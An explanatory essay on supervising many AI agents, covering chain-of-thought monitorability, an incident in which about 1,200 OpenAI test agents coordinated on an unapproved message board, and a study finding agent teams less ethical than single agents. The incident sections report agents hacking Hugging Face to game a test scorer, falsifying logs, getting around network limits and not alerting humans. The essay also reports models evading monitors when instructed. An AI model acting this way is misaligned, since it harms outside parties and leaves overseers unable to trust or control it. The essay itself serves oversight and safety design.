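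An incomplete record can still be good enough for supervision if it reliably contains signs of serious misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in it as one safeguard among several, but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, agreed and named technical and commercial pressure as the threat.

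### Monitorability after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as a benefit for safety, because a model that can't control what it writes while reasoning will find it hard to tailor that text to a monitor.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

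The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it behaves worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's evidence therefore suggests that Astra misbehaves less often, but that its reasoning is a less dependable way to detect when it does. The company concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

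The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Base models that predict text better can do more unwritten reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI thinks that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

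A looped transformer sends data through some of its layers several times, so it can take more steps before it writes a token. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's use of this architecture in Astra alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

Training can also affect a model's written reasoning. If the program that scores the model's attempts sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that scoring programs accidentally saw the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

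The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

More text doesn't always help a monitor. Exame reports on an AISI simulation in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

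Results from tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Exame cites an OpenAI study in which six models sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test and in 5% to 24% of real coding sessions.

### Checking outputs without trusting the reasoning

A supervisor can check the results of some small calls without relying on the model's reasoning. If a call reads one invoice and returns the amount due, they can compare that amount with the invoice, and this check works even if the model didn't give an honest account of how it found the number.

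Short calls also limit how much hidden computation can happen between one readable text and the next. Ought argued in a 2022 essay that limiting the computation people can't inspect makes it easier to know what each part of a system is doing. OpenAI's results suggest that cheap models may have an advantage here, since weaker base models can do less reasoning without writing it down. But those results are for individual models, and a system that makes a thousand calls can still combine their outputs badly.

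A builder can also read everything the harness passes between calls, but the provider decides who may read a strong model's full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process that reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Comparing inputs with outputs works less well for a software design or the diagnosis of an obscure bug, because a reviewer may need hours to decide whether the output follows from the input. Splitting this work into shorter calls helps only if it produces intermediate results that the reviewer can check independently. For example, a debugging agent could stop whenever it thinks it has found a cause and write a test that fails because of it. The reviewer can run that test, and confirm that it passes once the suspected cause is removed, without relying on the agent's explanation.

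## Supervising many agents at work

A reviewer can check one agent's bug fix by reading the change and running a test. But several hundred agents working at once produce more than people can read, and no single log shows what the group did. A supervisor who approves each step separately can also approve something harmful, such as ten small changes that together make a valve leak.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for several days without OpenAI noticing what they were doing. Outside researchers later studied their messages and reasoning.

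### The Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and July 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

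The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. But they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some found a way to leave messages there.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and the message board let them look together. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would read their logs and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring program worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the answers they had would have passed.

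The group organised itself without a lead from OpenAI. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. The investigators think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. For example, some facts about the scorer emerged only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so only other agents could use them.

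Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack once it was under way. Many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. A search of all the logs found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

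Although the incident is strong evidence of what a group of agents can do, the unusual conditions make it a poor guide to how often ordinary groups would do it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. OpenAI says in its technical report that the research model had trained during a period when agents were already using an earlier message board, so it may have learned to look for one.

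### Warnings that reached the wrong people

Agents began leaving each other notes in the software service in May, and OpenAI had several chances to notice. Around May 26, an internal team saw one of the agents using the service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it.

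The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. The next day OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took the service offline, made some repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up the new message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until July 19, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

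The volume of text explains only part of this. In June people had read enough to know that agents were talking to each other. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time of the July repairs, or didn't see why it mattered. There was no rule that such a discovery stops the run, and nobody had the job of applying one.

### Reconstructing what the group did

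After the attack, Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The events showed what had happened on its systems, but the company couldn't tell which model was behind it. Wijk and colleagues had records from the agents' side: a copy of the message board and about 1,300 logs that included the agents' reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

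They could use this material to work out which agents had made each discovery, which had passed it on, and when others had joined in. They often needed both the messages, which showed what agents told each other, and the logs, which showed why an agent had sent a message and what others did after reading it.

The investigation left other questions open. Some agents had communicated elsewhere, and some logs broke off early. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

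The logs weren't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many logs ran to millions of tokens. If the logs averaged 2 million tokens, all 1,300 contain about 2 billion words, which would take one person 130,000 hours to read, or about 65 working years. Having Sol read them all once would cost roughly $10,000 at list price. The team used about $400,000 worth of calls in all.

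Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One of its agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol's agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

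OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, still called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access that US transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a fuller inquiry to trace such behaviour to its causes could take weeks or months.

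### When a team behaves worse than one agent

The incident has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the same model would have behaved better alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, made that comparison under controlled conditions in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model, then scored how well the results served the business and met ethical standards.

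Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on real cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. Seven models from different providers graded the proposals, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the ethical standard.

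In one job, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans and pointed out that poorer households and some minorities paid the most in fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products. It scored 7 out of 7 on ethics but only 2 on business. A team proposed finding these customers by postcode and selling them loans designed to be refinanced, which scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the team turned these into a plan to document the scheme so the bank could defend it to regulators.

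The other two tasks were software projects, which the researchers could score by running the programs. One was a news recommender that gained more views by recommending false stories. The other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The table shows the average difference between teams and single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative ethics figure means the teams did worse.

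| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, single agents refused consulting jobs more often than teams did, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics. But excluding refusals still left 78% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

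With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. The average gap was small on the consulting jobs, but in two of the ten scenarios teams running Opus 4.5 occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, and a supervisor has to worry about those more than about the average.

The gap doesn't appear with every model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly. All of these models are from 2025, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and most work gives agents less reason to act unethically.

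Based on the logs, there seem to be two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on them without considering ethics because their instructions didn't mention it. Agents that did object had little effect, since the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

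Some of these failures look more like poor coordination than bad intent. In one news recommender, one agent's documentation said the system would minimise misinformation, but another agent's code ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. A reviewer who read only the documentation would have missed the problem, and one who read the code without knowing the goal might have missed it too. Running the program and counting the false articles would have exposed it.

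### More work than people can review

Review can become a bottleneck well before a company runs hundreds of agents. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. In July 2026, He et al. reported that pull requests per developer had doubled.

Suppose a team can review 40 pull requests a day and its output doubles from 30 to 60. The backlog then grows by 20 a day. After 20 working days, 400 pull requests are waiting, and a new one takes ten days to reach the front of the queue. The team has to hire reviewers, let agents do some of the reviewing, or look at each change less carefully.

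A swarm produces far more work than extra hires could review. Even Cursor's newer, slower harness made roughly 970 commits in two hours while rebuilding SQLite. At five minutes per commit, checking them would take about 81 hours, so about 40 people would have to review without a break to keep up.

But if only the finished program matters, nobody needs to read every commit. One person reading 300 lines an hour could get through the 9,908-line database engine from one of the newer runs in about 33 hours.

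Waiting to check the finished product works only if the agents do nothing irreversible first. An agent that sends an email, spends money or breaks into another company's computers has already done the damage by the time someone reads its log. Reading everything live wasn't realistic on OpenAI's message board, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, or more than six a minute. A person who needed ten seconds per message would have fallen behind, and most messages were hard to understand without knowing what the agents were working on.

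### Reviewers that see different things

Agents can do much of the reviewing, but a second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. Together they miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if the second overlooks half of what the first overlooked.

Cursor tries to make its reviewers' mistakes differ by giving them different views of the same work. Cognition's experience offers some support for this, since a reviewer there did best when it had seen none of the coding agent's earlier work. But Cursor's results don't isolate the effect of its reviewers.

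In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the change they were given. So at least one reviewer needs to compare the finished result with the original goal, including limits that no individual assignment mentions. This reviewer should preferably run on a different model from the workers, because copies of one model tend to miss the same problems.

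Sampled audits let people check the reviewers. They are good for estimating how often ordinary mistakes occur, and they can also reveal that a group of agents is doing something unexpected. Suppose OpenAI had 40,000 agents running, of which 1,200 used the message board. A random sample of 100 logs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those agents. After the first three hours, when only 53 agents were on the board, the chance would have been about 12%. Random sampling would probably have caught the group, but perhaps only after it had grown large. Auditors should also watch every place where agents can leave something for each other, since one look at the message board would have revealed more than reading a hundred logs.

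### Permissions, stopping rules and a person in charge

Limiting what each worker can do reduces the harm it can cause if a review misses something. A worker that summarises inspection reports needs to read its own reports and return text, but it doesn't need internet access or a password. If every worker also has its own credentials, the operator can see what each one did and revoke its access. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the software service, and the company removed it from new runs after the July outage.

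Narrow permissions protect much less if workers can talk freely. Suppose each of 100 workers may open only one file, each for a different customer. If they can message each other, any worker can ask for the contents of the other 99 files, so in effect each has access to them all. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents shared the access they gained, and one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds. A builder should treat messaging as a separate permission and grant it only where the job requires it.

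The agents on the message board had their own stopping rules, which let them announce a "hold" on shared equipment or veto another agent's plan. This sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent complied. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. No veto stopped the attack, because most of the group supported it.

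The decisive stopping rule therefore has to be in the harness or another system that the agents can't change. For example, it could pause a run whenever a worker contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. Such a rule will sometimes raise false alarms. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance per day of setting one off, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Stopping the whole group each time would make it nearly useless. A workable compromise is to pause only the one worker at first, and to stop everyone if several workers trigger the same alarm or if the alarm concerns something serious, such as access to another company's systems.

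Someone also has to decide what happens next. Shen and colleagues compare their reviewers' behaviour to the diffusion of responsibility among people, where everyone assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem in May and June, but the leaders who could have connected them didn't have all the information. A named person can't read everything a thousand agents write, but can make sure that alerts arrive in one place, that stopping rules exist before the run starts, and that nobody restarts the agents without an explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes centralising its incident response.

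These measures address failures that occurred, but neither OpenAI nor Shen and colleagues report a controlled test of how well the measures work. Shen and colleagues leave monitoring agents and group-wide limits to future research.

### Many calls without many agents

A system with more calls isn't always harder to supervise. Suppose each of a thousand calls reads one inspection report and picks one of 20 fault types. The calls have no tools and cannot communicate with each other, and the harness rejects any output that isn't on the list. The worst a call can do is choose the wrong label. A builder can state this limit on each call before the job starts, and it stays the same for a million reports.

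A single capable agent with internet access and a password has no such limit. On May 8, before the message board existed, an OpenAI agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried on its own to get around the network restrictions. The attempt failed, but it shows that an agent can overstep its task without other agents being involved. For routine work, then, a fixed pipeline of simple calls can be much easier to keep within bounds than one strong agent.

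The limit applies only to what a call can do directly. If ordinary code orders a new valve whenever a report is labeled "cracked", a biased model can still waste a lot of money. A person can also misuse harmless calls by splitting a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Shen and colleagues, showed that combinations of individually safe models can be misused in this way. A model can't refuse the whole request when each call contains only part of it.

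Builders also tend to add abilities over time. Someone may give the calls a web search to look up part numbers, and later let them write to the maintenance database so that nobody has to copy the results by hand. Each addition saves work. But after the second, a wrong label can change the record a repair crew relies on, and text on a web page can influence what a call writes there. The builder then needs to set the permissions again, even though the number of calls hasn't changed.
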